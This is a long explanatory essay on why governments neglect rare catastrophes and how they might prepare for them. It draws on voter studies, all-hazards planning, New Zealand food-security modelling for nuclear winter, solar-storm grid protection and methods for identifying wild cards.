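A government that takes a rare risk seriously may still win few votes by preparing for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness over the previous three years. They covered the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

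Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated what the preparedness money achieved by comparing it with later damage in the same counties. A 1% increase in preparedness, about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four years by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. So each dollar saved

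$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37.

Adding savings in later years, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, brings the total to about $15.

That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for savings in the first four years. It is also an average, and the authors note that the next project on the list would probably save less than those already built. Most of the money went towards frequent hazards such as floods and fires, so savings appeared within a few years. A grain reserve for a magnitude-7 eruption would almost certainly show no savings over the same period, even if it were worth having.

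Healy and Malhotra also looked at why voters ignored preparedness. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending mostly pays for shared benefits, which may be why it won no votes. Doubt about which president deserved the credit was probably not the main reason, since voters also ignored projects that a president had started and finished within one term. Short-sightedness was also a less convincing explanation, because the results were similar when they counted only spending in the year before an election.

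In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Since 1990, American voters had approved 82% of the disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with about 75% of all measures from legislatures, although only eleven were on prevention.

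The two studies can both be right, because Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, whereas many of the voters Healy and Malhotra studied may never have heard about the preparedness money. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which attributed opposition to a lack of information about the benefits rather than a lack of disaster experience. Politicians may also misjudge voters. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think the public cares more about relief than prevention.

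None of this research tested whether people support preparing for something as unlikely as a magnitude-7 eruption. Voters who approve of flood defences might think a reserve of cold-tolerant seed is a waste of money, or might never have considered it.

### Costs now, benefits elsewhere

Short terms of office make preparing for rare events especially unattractive to politicians. More than 99% of five-year governments that paid to prepare for a magnitude-7 eruption would leave office before it happened, having spent money they could have used for hospitals or tax cuts. In Hilton's evidence to parliament, a former civil servant who had worked on public health described a natural tendency to put immediate needs first when budgets fall. Longer terms would help only a little, because even a ten-year government would have a 98% chance of seeing no such eruption.

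Many of the benefits of reducing catastrophic risk also go to other countries. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a paper on attitudes to human extinction, cites the argument that such work is a public good, meaning that people who don't pay for it can't be kept from benefiting. Suppose a global volcano-monitoring network cost £50 million a year and reduced expected annual losses by £1 billion. A country that would suffer 3% of the damage would gain £30 million a year. It would lose money by paying for the network alone, even though the total benefit is twenty times the cost, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

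Departments can also neglect a risk that they share. A year of poor harvests would affect food, trade, health and public order, but a department that prepared for it would pay the whole cost from its own budget and get only part of the benefit. In their research review *High impact low probability events*, McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) found that agencies often work together badly because it isn't clear who is accountable. They think this is a particular problem in quiet periods, when the event seems too remote to justify spending. Nobody is likely to ask why a department didn't prepare for an eruption that never happened, whereas an official who ignores a flood warning might have to explain that decision within a year.

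### Waiting for the last disaster

A disaster can quickly change what officials consider worth planning for. Officials added volcanic ash to the British assessment only after Iceland's eruptions of 2010 and 2011, though Hilton argues that evidence from the Laki eruption of 1783 and 1784 had already made another such event look highly probable. The delay was partly excusable, because an eighteenth-century eruption couldn't show what ash would do to air travel. But officials could still have worked out the risk from the old records and what engineers knew about aircraft.

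Hilton gives other examples. Disinformation entered the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on the country's 5G phone network. Officials based their pandemic estimates largely on outbreaks since 1918 and did not consider the nineteenth-century cholera pandemics or earlier plagues. Governments often tighten financial rules after a crisis and then relax them before the next one.

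What psychologists call the availability heuristic helps explain this pattern. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, so a recent disaster seems likely and one from the eighteenth century doesn't. Some change after a disaster is reasonable, since it can reveal weaknesses nobody had noticed. But if the record already shows ten eruptions in a thousand years, one more should raise the estimated rate by only about a tenth.

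Hilton and the researcher Caroline Baylon interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, mostly before COVID-19. Some worried that decision-makers wouldn't engage unless officials could be "very clear about a concrete imminent risk". Officials usually can't meet that standard for a wild card until it is too late to prepare, because they can describe an eruption in detail but can't say that it is coming soon. The interviews can't show how common the attitude is, because the group was small and Hilton was already campaigning for parliament to examine extreme risks.

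Officials may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that beliefs about risk spread partly because people learn from what others seem to believe, and partly because they adjust what they say in public to be accepted. They used this to explain how alarm grows, but the wish to be accepted could also keep an official from mentioning a danger that colleagues find absurd. The officers who refused to play Ridgway's Pearl Harbor war game reacted much like those colleagues, and supporters of asteroid defence had to overcome ridicule before governments took them seriously. These anecdotes don't show how many warnings go unspoken.

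### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, named the neglect of rare catastrophes after the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share because each gains by taking more. Fishing crews can empty a sea this way, but they can see their catches shrinking, and a society that learns from the experience can agree on limits. With a rare global catastrophe, people may have no earlier case to learn from and no chance to try again.

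The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture Wiener gave there, lists three main causes of the neglect:

- **Unavailability.** People can't easily recall an example of the event, so they underestimate it. This is the availability heuristic working in reverse.
- **Mass numbing.** People's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. A disaster that would kill a million people doesn't feel a thousand times worse than one that would kill a thousand.
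- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of punishment or lawsuits does too little to discourage those who might cause a catastrophe. A company can't pay for damage worth many times its assets, and there might be no working courts left to make it pay.

Underdeterrence applies only to catastrophes that people cause, since nobody can sue a volcano. The other two could apply to almost any wild card.

Wiener argues that the best reason to act early on rare catastrophes is that people can't learn about them from experience, rather than that the risk is uncertain. Scientists have estimated the probability of a large volcanic eruption fairly well, but even a better estimate wouldn't give governments practice in feeding people through a year of failed harvests. Smaller events can provide some experience, but they can also mislead, as SARS did when British officials used it as their model for new diseases.

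Wiener also suggests that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, though the reverse is usually true of familiar dangers. The volcanologists' complaints about neglect fit that pattern. The public wouldn't necessarily oppose preparing, given the support for prevention that Gilens and colleagues found. Wiener doesn't think every precaution is worth taking, since some could create new dangers. An attempt to manipulate magma, for instance, might conceivably set off the eruption it was meant to prevent.

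### When a rare risk gets too much attention

Terrorism is the usual counterexample to the idea that people neglect rare catastrophes. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and pay little attention to its likelihood. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, a paper on attitudes to self-driving cars, cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people's reactions to emotionally charged outcomes hardly changed as the probability rose from 1% to 99%. The paper also gives terrorism as an example of probability neglect, because officials and the public react to it far more strongly than to road accidents, which are much more likely to kill them.

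Overreaction can itself cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) reports the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that this led to a significant increase in deaths. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* describes a dramatic rise in American homeland security spending after 2001 and suggests that public fear of terrorism can cause overinvestment. Government spending is harder to judge, though, because attackers look for weak points, and a low death toll may partly be a result of the spending.

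Whether people neglect a rare catastrophe or overreact to it may depend largely on how easily they can picture it. They treat its probability as zero if they can't picture it, and may hardly consider the probability if they can picture it vividly. This could explain why McClelland and colleagues found that people bid either nothing or far too much for insurance against a 1% chance of loss, although their experiment didn't test this explanation.

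An event's severity doesn't seem to be enough to attract attention. McMillan and colleagues describe research by Slovic and others that found people fear risks that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable or unfamiliar. A magnitude-7 eruption has all these features, but most people never think about one. In the laboratory study *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people gave too little weight to rare outcomes, even extreme ones, although the effect was weaker for extreme outcomes.

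Terrorism differs from the eruption mainly in having recent, widely filmed examples and people who keep it in the news. According to *Quantifying Harm*, people who underweight a risk can start to overweight it after a bad recent experience. Kuran and Sunstein describe how activists can spread such alarm by keeping the danger in public discussion, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes with harmful results. An eruption that ruined harvests next year would probably get similar attention, and governments might spend heavily on volcanic risk for a while.

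Governments that focus on one vivid danger can end up spending less on others. Healy and Malhotra found that American spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, and they attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Spending rose to $3.55 if grants to fire departments are included, but most of those grants were related to terrorism. Some of the equipment they paid for would also have been useful in a natural disaster.

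## What generic resilience covers and what it leaves out

Firefighters can also use equipment bought for responding to terrorist attacks to fight wildfires. Emergency planners rely on this kind of overlap in all-hazards planning, building capacity for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties, power cuts and food shortages. A country that has never planned for a particular wild card would have to get through it mostly with this general capacity.

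### How all-hazards planning works

Planners list the consequences, estimate how much help each emergency would require, and then set a target for each capacity. One simple rule is to make each capacity large enough for the most demanding emergency on the list, as in this table for an imaginary region.

| Emergency | People needing shelter | Patients needing hospital | Sites needing generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
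| River flood | 8,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Power failure | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Chemical leak | 3,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Target | 8,000 | 600 | 150 |

The region then buys equipment, trains staff and holds exercises to find faults, such as a generator that doesn't fit a hospital's wiring. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British emergency services, councils and health bodies must assess local risks, write emergency plans and arrange to warn the public. Transport and utility companies have lighter duties, mainly to cooperate and share information.

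The imaginary region could now cope with some emergencies that nobody had listed. For example, it would have enough beds and shelter if an explosion injured 400 people and drove 2,000 from their homes. But a wild card could require more beds than the target, or something with no column in the table, such as seed for a colder climate.

The rule also assumes that emergencies happen one at a time. If the flood caused the power failure, the region would need 9,000 shelter places and 170 generators at once, and would have too few of both. A House of Lords committee on national resilience found that existing UK plans too often deal with individual emergencies rather than "cascading crises", according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Planners can correct this within the all-hazards approach by adding combined emergencies to the list.

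### The case for general resilience

In 2021 an earlier House of Lords committee wanted the government to stop concentrating on forecasting and reducing separate risks and to build generalised resilience instead. It argued that risks were becoming harder to predict as societies became more interconnected. Several witnesses also blamed the pursuit of efficiency. Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, thought societies had arguably become less resilient as they became more efficient. A shop that receives food just in time for sale, for example, has little in reserve if deliveries stop.

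Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the committee that Britain was weakest at dealing with events it had failed to foresee despite its best efforts. He wanted flexible responses that would work even if officials had guessed wrong about what would happen. The coronavirus pandemic supports his argument, because a stock of influenza drugs does nothing against a coronavirus, while laboratories able to test for any new virus would help with either.

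General capacities are also more likely to be useful. Suppose that twenty unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any year. A generator that helps in all of them would have about a 3.9% chance of being useful in a given year, and a 63% chance over a working life of 25 years. For equipment that helps in only one of the disasters, the chances would be 0.2% and 4.9%. If the two cost the same, the specialised equipment would have to do about twenty times as much good in its one disaster as the generator does in each of the twenty to be equally worthwhile. Planners can also justify buying the generator without naming all twenty disasters correctly.

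Tim Watson, who directed a cyber security centre at the University of Warwick, warned the Lords committee that people who optimise for a list of threats often damage general resilience. He still called listing threats "a really good thing to do", and the committee wanted a short list of catastrophes that need specialised planning. Watson and the committee disagreed with conventional planners mainly about whether general resilience or planning for named risks should come first.

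*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) is the best collection of evidence on general resilience to very large catastrophes. It reviews 152 documents on nuclear war, large eruptions, asteroids, pandemics and the loss of infrastructure over whole continents. Effective government, social cohesion, low inequality, decentralisation and a large industrial base seemed to help against all of these. COVID-19 provides some evidence for this, since places with less corruption and more effective governments tended to have fewer deaths. So did places with lower income inequality, except for islands.

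However, much of the evidence is thin. Jehn and colleagues included a factor if even one document linked it to resilience, and the link could be purely theoretical. They kept 75 of the 3,200 records from a database search, and experts added 77 more documents from their own knowledge. This was a reasonable way to survey a small and scattered field, but it can't show how much difference each factor makes. Some of the factors, such as low inequality and high trust, are also advantages that some countries happen to have and that a planning office can't create by order.

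### Four wild cards against ordinary capacities

The table compares what a well-prepared country might already have with what it would need in four wild cards. The sunlight column assumes that a nuclear war or eruption happened elsewhere, and the asteroid column assumes destruction across one region. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Ordinary capacity | Sudden loss of sunlight | Extreme solar storm | Engineered pandemic | Asteroid impact |
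| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency communications | Helps | Helps if it works without satellites or mains power | Helps | Helps outside the destroyed area |
| Extra hospital capacity | Little use against hunger | Helps | Too small | Too small |
| Generators and fuel | Helps farms, but too small | Too small for a blackout of weeks | Helps if absent workers cause power cuts | Too small |
| Food for days or weeks | Too small | Too small in a long blackout | Helps people stay at home | Helps survivors |
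| Evacuation and shelters | Irrelevant | Mostly irrelevant | Could spread infection | Helps if there is a warning |
| Protective equipment and tests | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helps, but too small | Mostly irrelevant |
| Help from abroad | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Helps |
| Missing from a general plan | Cold-tolerant seed; new food sources; trade agreements | Spare large transformers; shutdown rules | Rapid vaccine production; border plans | A way to deflect the asteroid |

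General capacities would be useful in all four cases, but many of them would be far too small. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts et al., 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives three features that help explain why. Catastrophes generally do more severe damage than other emergencies, cover a larger area and last longer. Severe damage can exceed the targets that planners set. When the damage covers a large area, neighbouring regions can't lend ambulances or generators because they need their own. If the emergency lasts for months, a reserve meant to last a week doesn't help much.

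Roberts and his colleagues offer emergency managers questions for recognising early that an incident could become catastrophic. This could save time, since a manager who expects a power cut to last two days will use fuel differently from one who expects two months. But recognising a catastrophe early can't supply a vaccine or a spare transformer that doesn't exist.

The pandemic column is the hardest to judge, because good general health care clearly matters. Before COVID-19, researchers had scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and Jehn and colleagues report that countries with higher scores generally had fewer excess deaths. Islands were the exception, with 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though their health systems generally scored worse. Controlling who entered seems to have made up for weaker preparation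 in other respects.

Places that tried to keep Covid-19 out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 more. This comparison exaggerates what a border plan could achieve for most countries, because many of the successful places were islands. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. An island country therefore has a good reason to prepare quarantine sites and border powers in advance, while a country with busy land borders might gain more from tests and protective equipment. In an engineered pandemic deadly enough to keep people away from work, both kinds of country would also have to protect the staff who run their power stations and food supply.

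### Feeding a country through weak sunlight

Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight much as the sulphur haze from a volcanic eruption does. In either case, farmers far from the disaster would face colder weather, changes in rainfall and unseasonal frosts.

Researchers have studied this problem in unusual detail for New Zealand, which is far from likely nuclear targets and surrounded by ocean that would moderate the cooling. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023) examines whether the country could feed its 5.1 million people on frost-resistant crops if all trade stopped. It uses four scenarios, ranging from a war with no effect on the climate to one that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere.

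| Scenario | Fall in food production | Shortfall if farmers grew only today's amount of frost-resistant crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War with no effect on the climate | 0% | 26% |
| Regional war, 5 million tonnes of soot | 8% | 32% |
| Large war, 2 °C cooler in summer | 28% | 47% |
| Large war, 150 million tonnes of soot | 61% | 71% |

Wilson and colleagues give the first and last shortfalls, and the other two follow from them. Today's frost-resistant crops could meet 74% of the population's needs in a normal year. If yields fell by 61%, they would meet about 29% (74% × 0.39). Farmers would have to plant these crops on about three and a half times as much land to make up the difference.

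The researchers also worked out which crops would feed everyone from the least land. They used linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of quantities within fixed limits. For each crop *i*, let *a* be the area planted, *y* the yield per hectare, *e* the energy per tonne and *p* the protein per tonne. The problem is then to

minimise Σ aᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢyᵢeᵢ ≥ E and Σ aᵢyᵢpᵢ ≥ P,

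where E and P are the energy and protein that the population needs. They set these at 8,686 kilojoules and 81 grams per person per day, the amounts New Zealanders already eat.

The best combination was wheat and carrots. On the study's figures, a hectare of wheat supplies enough energy for about 44 people for a year and enough protein for about 45. A hectare of carrots supplies energy for 59 people but protein for only 24. Growing mostly wheat with a few carrots therefore uses slightly less land than growing wheat alone. This mix would need roughly 116,000 hectares at normal yields and 300,000 if yields fell by 61%. The calculation leaves out people's need for vitamins, fats and some variety.

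New Zealand might not need this diet. Its food exports alone contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat, so even after a 61% fall they would cover the population's needs about one and a half times over. But most of that food is dairy, such as milk powder, which takes imported diesel and fertiliser, daily collection by lorry or train, and large, complex factories to produce. The country could have plenty of food or a severe shortage, depending largely on whether it could keep its dairy industry running. General resilience measures, such as fuel reserves and workshops that can make spare parts, would help considerably with that.

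Other preparations would be specific to the cold. A fall of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest by about 40 days in New Zealand's Canterbury region and might stop grain from ripening at all in Southland, further south. Unseasonal frosts could destroy potatoes and maize. After the Tambora eruption of 1815, frosts struck parts of the United States in June and August and parts of China in July. Farmers would want seed for hardy varieties, including autumn-sown wheat, before the first bad season.

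#### How long stored food would last

Stored food would give a country time to make these changes. Suppose a country normally grows exactly what it eats, can't trade and has four months' worth of food in store. If production fell by 8%, the store could fill the gap for 50 months. If it fell by 28%, the store would last about 14 months, and if it fell by 61%, less than seven. In that last case, rationing that cut consumption by a fifth would make the store last nearly ten months.

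By contrast, the climate modelling that Wilson and colleagues used for the worst scenario suggests that harvests would suffer for at least ten years. To cover a 61% shortfall for that long, a store would have to hold more than six years of normal food supplies. Reserves of that size would be extremely expensive, so a country would have to find other food or produce more while the store lasted.

These ten-year figures don't apply to the magnitude-7 eruption, whose haze might last only a year or two. Scientists also disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere, so the New Zealand study includes a scenario with no cooling. Nuclear war is also not necessarily very unlikely. Wilson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.3% to 3% a year for all kinds of nuclear war, or about 3% to 26% over a decade. A war that caused the worst of these scenarios would be less likely,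 but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much less likely.

#### Replacement foods

Researchers have looked at several foods that would need little sunlight or would grow well in cooler seas. Jehn and colleagues describe the main ones:

- Seaweed could provide a significant share of the world's calories, especially around South East Asia and along the Pacific coasts of Central and South America.
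- Bacteria that feed on methane can produce protein in industrial tanks.
- Factories could extract edible protein from leaves, and growers could raise fungi on wood.
- Paper mills, breweries and biorefineries could switch to making food.

People could also eat crops that farmers now feed to animals. Fish would be a poor substitute in most places, because models predict smaller catches.

None of these could start quickly without preparation. Owners would need engineering designs, experienced staff and fast construction methods ready beforehand to convert a factory in time. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Jehn wants governments to pay for pilot projects now, to learn which foods companies can produce at scale with little sunlight or no fertiliser. A failed pilot would also be useful, because it would stop a government from relying on a food that couldn't feed anyone in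 time.

Jehn also wants countries to agree on trade rules before a catastrophe. Even Australia, which the reviewed documents name as resilient more often than any other country, depends on imports of fuel and medicine. After Tambora, European countries avoided a worse famine by importing food from Russia. If every government banned exports during a global shortage, countries that couldn't feed themselves would starve sooner, and food producers might lose access to fuel and fertiliser. An agreement could easily collapse in a famine, but it would at least give governments an alternative to hoarding.

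Some effects of a catastrophe are easy to miss until somebody studies that catastrophe specifically. In a severe nuclear winter, the ground could freeze deeply enough to damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude, roughly the latitude of southern Florida. Wind and solar power would also produce less electricity.

New Zealand's government has taken up this research less readily than one might expect. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticised a draft official briefing on long-term hazards for focusing on familiar local ones and leaving out nuclear war, very large eruptions and engineered pandemics. They also did much of the research that makes New Zealand look resilient. Jehn and colleagues, who include Boyd, acknowledge that other countries may look less resilient only because nobody has studied them.

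### Replacing transformers after a solar storm

An extreme solar storm would call for different preparations, mostly for the electricity grid. Large transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter local networks. When a solar storm disturbs Earth's magnetic field, it drives currents through long power lines and into the transformers, which can overheat. The House of Lords committee, citing a 2013 engineering study, reported that a severe storm could disable transformers across Britain and that repairs could take weeks to months.

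Generators would help, but a hospital with a three-day tank would use nearly nineteen tanks of fuel in an eight-week blackout, and fuel depots and filling stations would need power too. The storm could also disable some of the general capacities that planners expected to use in responding to it. In 2021, British emergency services used a communications system that depended on GPS, which a severe storm could disable for a time.

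A grid company normally needs few spare transformers, because they seldom fail together. Suppose it keeps two and a storm destroys twenty. If manufacturers could deliver two a month, the last replacement would arrive after nine months. With ten spares, it would arrive after five. The extra eight might go almost unused in ordinary years, so a company planning for ordinary failures wouldn't buy them. Planners would also have to check that each spare fitted several sites and that crews could move such heavy equipment during a blackout.

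Operators could prevent some of the damage by switching off the grid before the storm arrived. Jehn and colleagues note that a grid is much less likely to suffer damage when it is off. But this would mean cutting power to millions of people on the basis of a forecast. If a shutdown cost £2 billion and prevented £40 billion of damage when the forecast was right, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a damaging storm was above 5%. But at 10%, nine out of ten shutdowns would look like mistakes afterwards. Operators would want clear legal authority, an agreed rule for when to shut down, and a tested way to restart the grid from nothing before they faced that choice.

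Researchers disagree about how bad an extreme storm would be, with estimates ranging from a large but manageable disruption to the loss of 10–15% of the global economy. This uncertainty is a reason to start with cheaper measures, such as shutdown rules and better forecasts, before stockpiling transformers.

Protection against solar storms would also help with another wild card, a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground. The explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, and one part of that pulse affects grids in much the same way as a solar storm. Another part resembles lightning, which grid companies already guard against. Neither protection would stop the first and fastest part, which would still threaten some electronics.

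### When resilience measures conflict

A country can't simply add more general resilience, because a measure that helps in one catastrophe can make another worse. A remote island can keep out a disease but may struggle to get help after losing its power grid. A large industrial base makes it easier to produce new foods, but it usually depends on digital systems that an attacker could disable. Ukrainian engineers restored their grid after Russian cyberattacks by operating it manually, which may be impossible on a more modern grid.

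Farming involves a similar choice. High-yield farms produce a large surplus, which would be valuable if sunlight failed, but they need fertiliser and pesticides that might run out if industry failed. Organic farms need fewer of these supplies but usually produce less food from the same land. Jehn and colleagues recommend a mixture of farming methods, which seems sensible but leaves open how much of each to keep. The right mixture depends on how likely and how bad the two catastrophes are, so even a planner who wants only general resilience has to think about particular events.

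Many measures still help in almost any catastrophe. The 2026 Lords committee recommended backup communications, regular tests of how different industries would cope together, and larger reserves of medicines, food and farming supplies. It also wanted a cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience. These measures would help a country in any of the four wild cards.

### When a specific plan adds something

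A specific plan is clearly worth considering when people can prevent an event but can't stop it once it has begun. To deflect an asteroid, a spacecraft has to reach it well before it reaches Earth. Arms control can make a nuclear war less likely but can't remove the soot from the sky afterward. Britain has explicitly put more effort into preventing an electromagnetic pulse attack than into protecting everything it might damage, partly because protection is expensive and hard to make complete.

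A general reserve may also fall short because replacements take a long time to prepare. In the worst sunlight scenario, the imaginary country's food store would run out in less than seven months. If building factories for replacement foods took a year, people would go hungry for more than five months before production began. Designs and trained crews that cut construction to six months would close the gap, and might cost far less than storing another five months of food. For other wild cards too, a general reserve is enough only if it lasts until people can obtain or make what they lack.

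Some responses also require equipment or legal powers that ordinary emergencies don't, such as spare large transformers or the authority to shut down a national grid. Officials can't always improvise these. Parliament might pass an emergency law in a day, but not during a blackout that has already destroyed the transformers.

Most emergency plans assume that help will eventually arrive from outside and that damaged systems will recover. Boyd and Wilson argue that New Zealand needs plans for the destruction of critical systems, not just their disruption. A country needs a stock of goods and a repair crew to get through a week-long port closure, but if the foreign factories that supply it no longer exist, it needs a way to make essential goods itself or live without them. Planners can easily overlook this difference because the first week of both emergencies might look the same.

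Specific planning matters most when the usual response would make things worse. Moving people into crowded shelters saves lives after a flood but could spread disease during a pandemic. Grid operators normally try to keep the power on, which could destroy their transformers in a solar storm. Governments that ban food exports to protect their own citizens can turn a shortage into a famine elsewhere, and then lose imports when other countries do the same. Extra supplies wouldn't correct these mistakes. Officials would need to know beforehand that the usual response was wrong, and to have practised a different one.

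Planners wouldn't necessarily need a separate plan for every named catastrophe. A nuclear war, a huge eruption and a large asteroid could all reduce sunlight, so one plan for growing food in the cold could serve after any of them. They would have to allow for different durations, and for fallout after a war, but could use the same seed, factory designs and trade agreements.

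## How governments and futurists have searched for wild cards

Someone has to name a catastrophe and persuade others to take it seriously before anyone can plan for its effects, such as having to grow food in the cold. Futurists have been searching for wild cards since the early 1990s, and several governments now run their own searches. Most searches follow roughly the same steps. Searchers gather candidate events, describe what each would do, look for signs that one may be coming, score them, and report to someone with the money or authority to act. These searches have named many events but led to few plans or budgets.

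### Gathering candidates

People looking for wild cards usually begin with horizon scanning, which means reading widely for early signs of change, and then consult experts. Bengston describes a study of European transport in which Aharon Hauptman and two colleagues scanned publications about the future, interviewed specialists and held brainstorming sessions. They then surveyed experts to choose and assess 14 wild cards. The experts estimated how likely each one was over several periods, how it would affect each part of the industry and how important it was to prepare for it. They also suggested early warning signs. The work took a lot of busy people's time, and the researchers did it only once, so nobody kept the list up to date.

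A similar study of online shopping in China produced 27 possible disruptions. Its researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers after each round. Anonymity stops a senior person from dominating the discussion. But the method encourages experts to move towards the group's view, which is a drawback when the aim is to find events that most experts would dismiss.

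The 2012 Blackett Review, published by Britain's Government Office for Science, also warned that experts are often reluctant to consider risks outside their "comfort zones" and may reject evidence because their colleagues would find the idea too improbable. It suggested bringing together people from many disciplines, encouraging them to speak candidly, and using red teaming, a military technique in which a group looks for weaknesses in its own side's plans.

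Others have used fiction to find wild cards. iKnow, a project funded by the European Commission around 2010, searched science fiction systematically for wild cards and had experts assess them online. It collected hundreds of wild cards and weak signals to inform European science and technology policy. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future held a public writing competition about black swans, received 132 short stories and published the best twenty. Their subjects included energy shortages, organised crime and Asia's growing role in world politics, which was already expected by then. Judges of a story competition reward good stories, so someone still has to work out which of the events are plausible and would matter.

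Informal methods may be better at finding sudden breaks with the past. Bengston cites a review of 22 scenario studies, half of which included gradual or abrupt discontinuities. All but one of those relied on group discussion and intuition, while the studies without discontinuities used more formal methods, such as computer models. But the method may not be the cause, since organisations might choose workshops when they want to think about shocks and models when they want a forecast.

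### Describing an event and looking for signs of it

A label such as "nuclear attack" is too vague to plan for, so people looking for wild cards next work out what the event would do. One common technique is the futures wheel, in which a group writes down an event's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on. Bengston and two colleagues used it to explore abrupt climate change and listed more than two hundred possible consequences, some of which were wild cards themselves. Brainstorming can't show which of these consequences are likely.

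A simulation can sometimes narrow down the preparations for a wild card. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the record of an American workshop, describes a model of the first three days after a small nuclear weapon explodes in central Washington. Madhav Marathe's team at the University of Virginia modelled roads, electricity, phones and the behaviour of survivors, who might try to escape, seek medical care or look for their families. Electricity in the area might take two or three years to return, but the power failure spread relatively little. In the model, restoring even part of the phone network helped disproportionately, and engineers can do that with phone masts on wheels. This gives planners a reason to buy such masts, although the result depends on assumptions about how people would behave in an event that no modern city has experienced.

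Governments and futurists also look for weak signals, an idea that the management scholar Igor Ansoff developed in the 1970s to help companies notice threats early. Some signals, such as tremors near a volcano, can suggest that an event is close. Others suggest only that it has become more likely. The destruction of tropical forests, for example, may make outbreaks of new diseases more common without indicating when or where one will start. Some events give no usable warning. The Government Office for Science noted in 2012 that nobody had found a reliable sign of an impending earthquake.

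Most odd reports lead nowhere, which makes even a good filter hard to use. Suppose analysts read 10,000 unusual reports a year, and ten of them really do point to a coming disaster. If the analysts recognise 80% of the real signals and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they will raise

(10 × 0.8) + (9,990 × 0.05) ≈ 508 alarms,

of which eight are real. Officials who have checked more than sixty false alarms for every real one may well stop paying attention.

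The Blackett panel suggested that analysts judging a surprising report ask how reliable each source is, whether the sources are independent and whether they contradict each other. Independence matters because ten newspapers repeating one rumour are no better than a single source.

### Ways of scoring wild cards

John Petersen's *Out of the Blue* combined ratings of several factors into an index of each wild card's impact. The factors included how quickly the event would change things, how far its effects would reach, how vulnerable people were to it and how uncertain the outcome would be. Speed mattered to Petersen because governments tend to respond slowly. *Governance at the Leading Edge* (2008), an article in the Singapore civil service journal *ETHOS*, summarises the concern that wild cards demand a fast, united response, while governments tend to react to warnings with discussion and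 compromise.

This kind of index can rank a less harmful event above a more harmful one. Suppose someone rates two invented events from 1 to 5 on each of those four factors and adds up the ratings.

| | Speed | Reach | Vulnerability | Uncertainty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack closes one country's banks | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Harvests fail worldwide over several years | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 |

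The cyberattack gets a higher total than the failed harvests, even though the failed harvests could kill far more people. The total is therefore a poor guide to which event would do more harm, though it may be a fair guide to which would catch a government unprepared.

In 2011 the American futurist Oliver Markley proposed judging wild cards by their credibility as well as their probability and impact. He was interested in events that experts consider likely but that other important people don't believe in. His four types of wild card all have a high impact. The examples in this table are not his.

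| Type | Probability | Credibility | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Low | High | A large asteroid strikes a city |
| II | High | Low | Global warming around 1980, when few people outside science had heard of it |
| III | High | Disputed | Global warming in the 2000s, when politicians argued about whether it was real |
| IV | High | High | Another pandemic, now that everyone remembers COVID-19 |

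The global warming examples show that an event can change type without becoming more likely. Markley also proposed interview questions for experts about how probable an event is, how disruptive it would be, why non-experts don't believe in it and what might convince them. Answers to the last question could be especially useful, because an adviser can use them to decide what evidence to collect.

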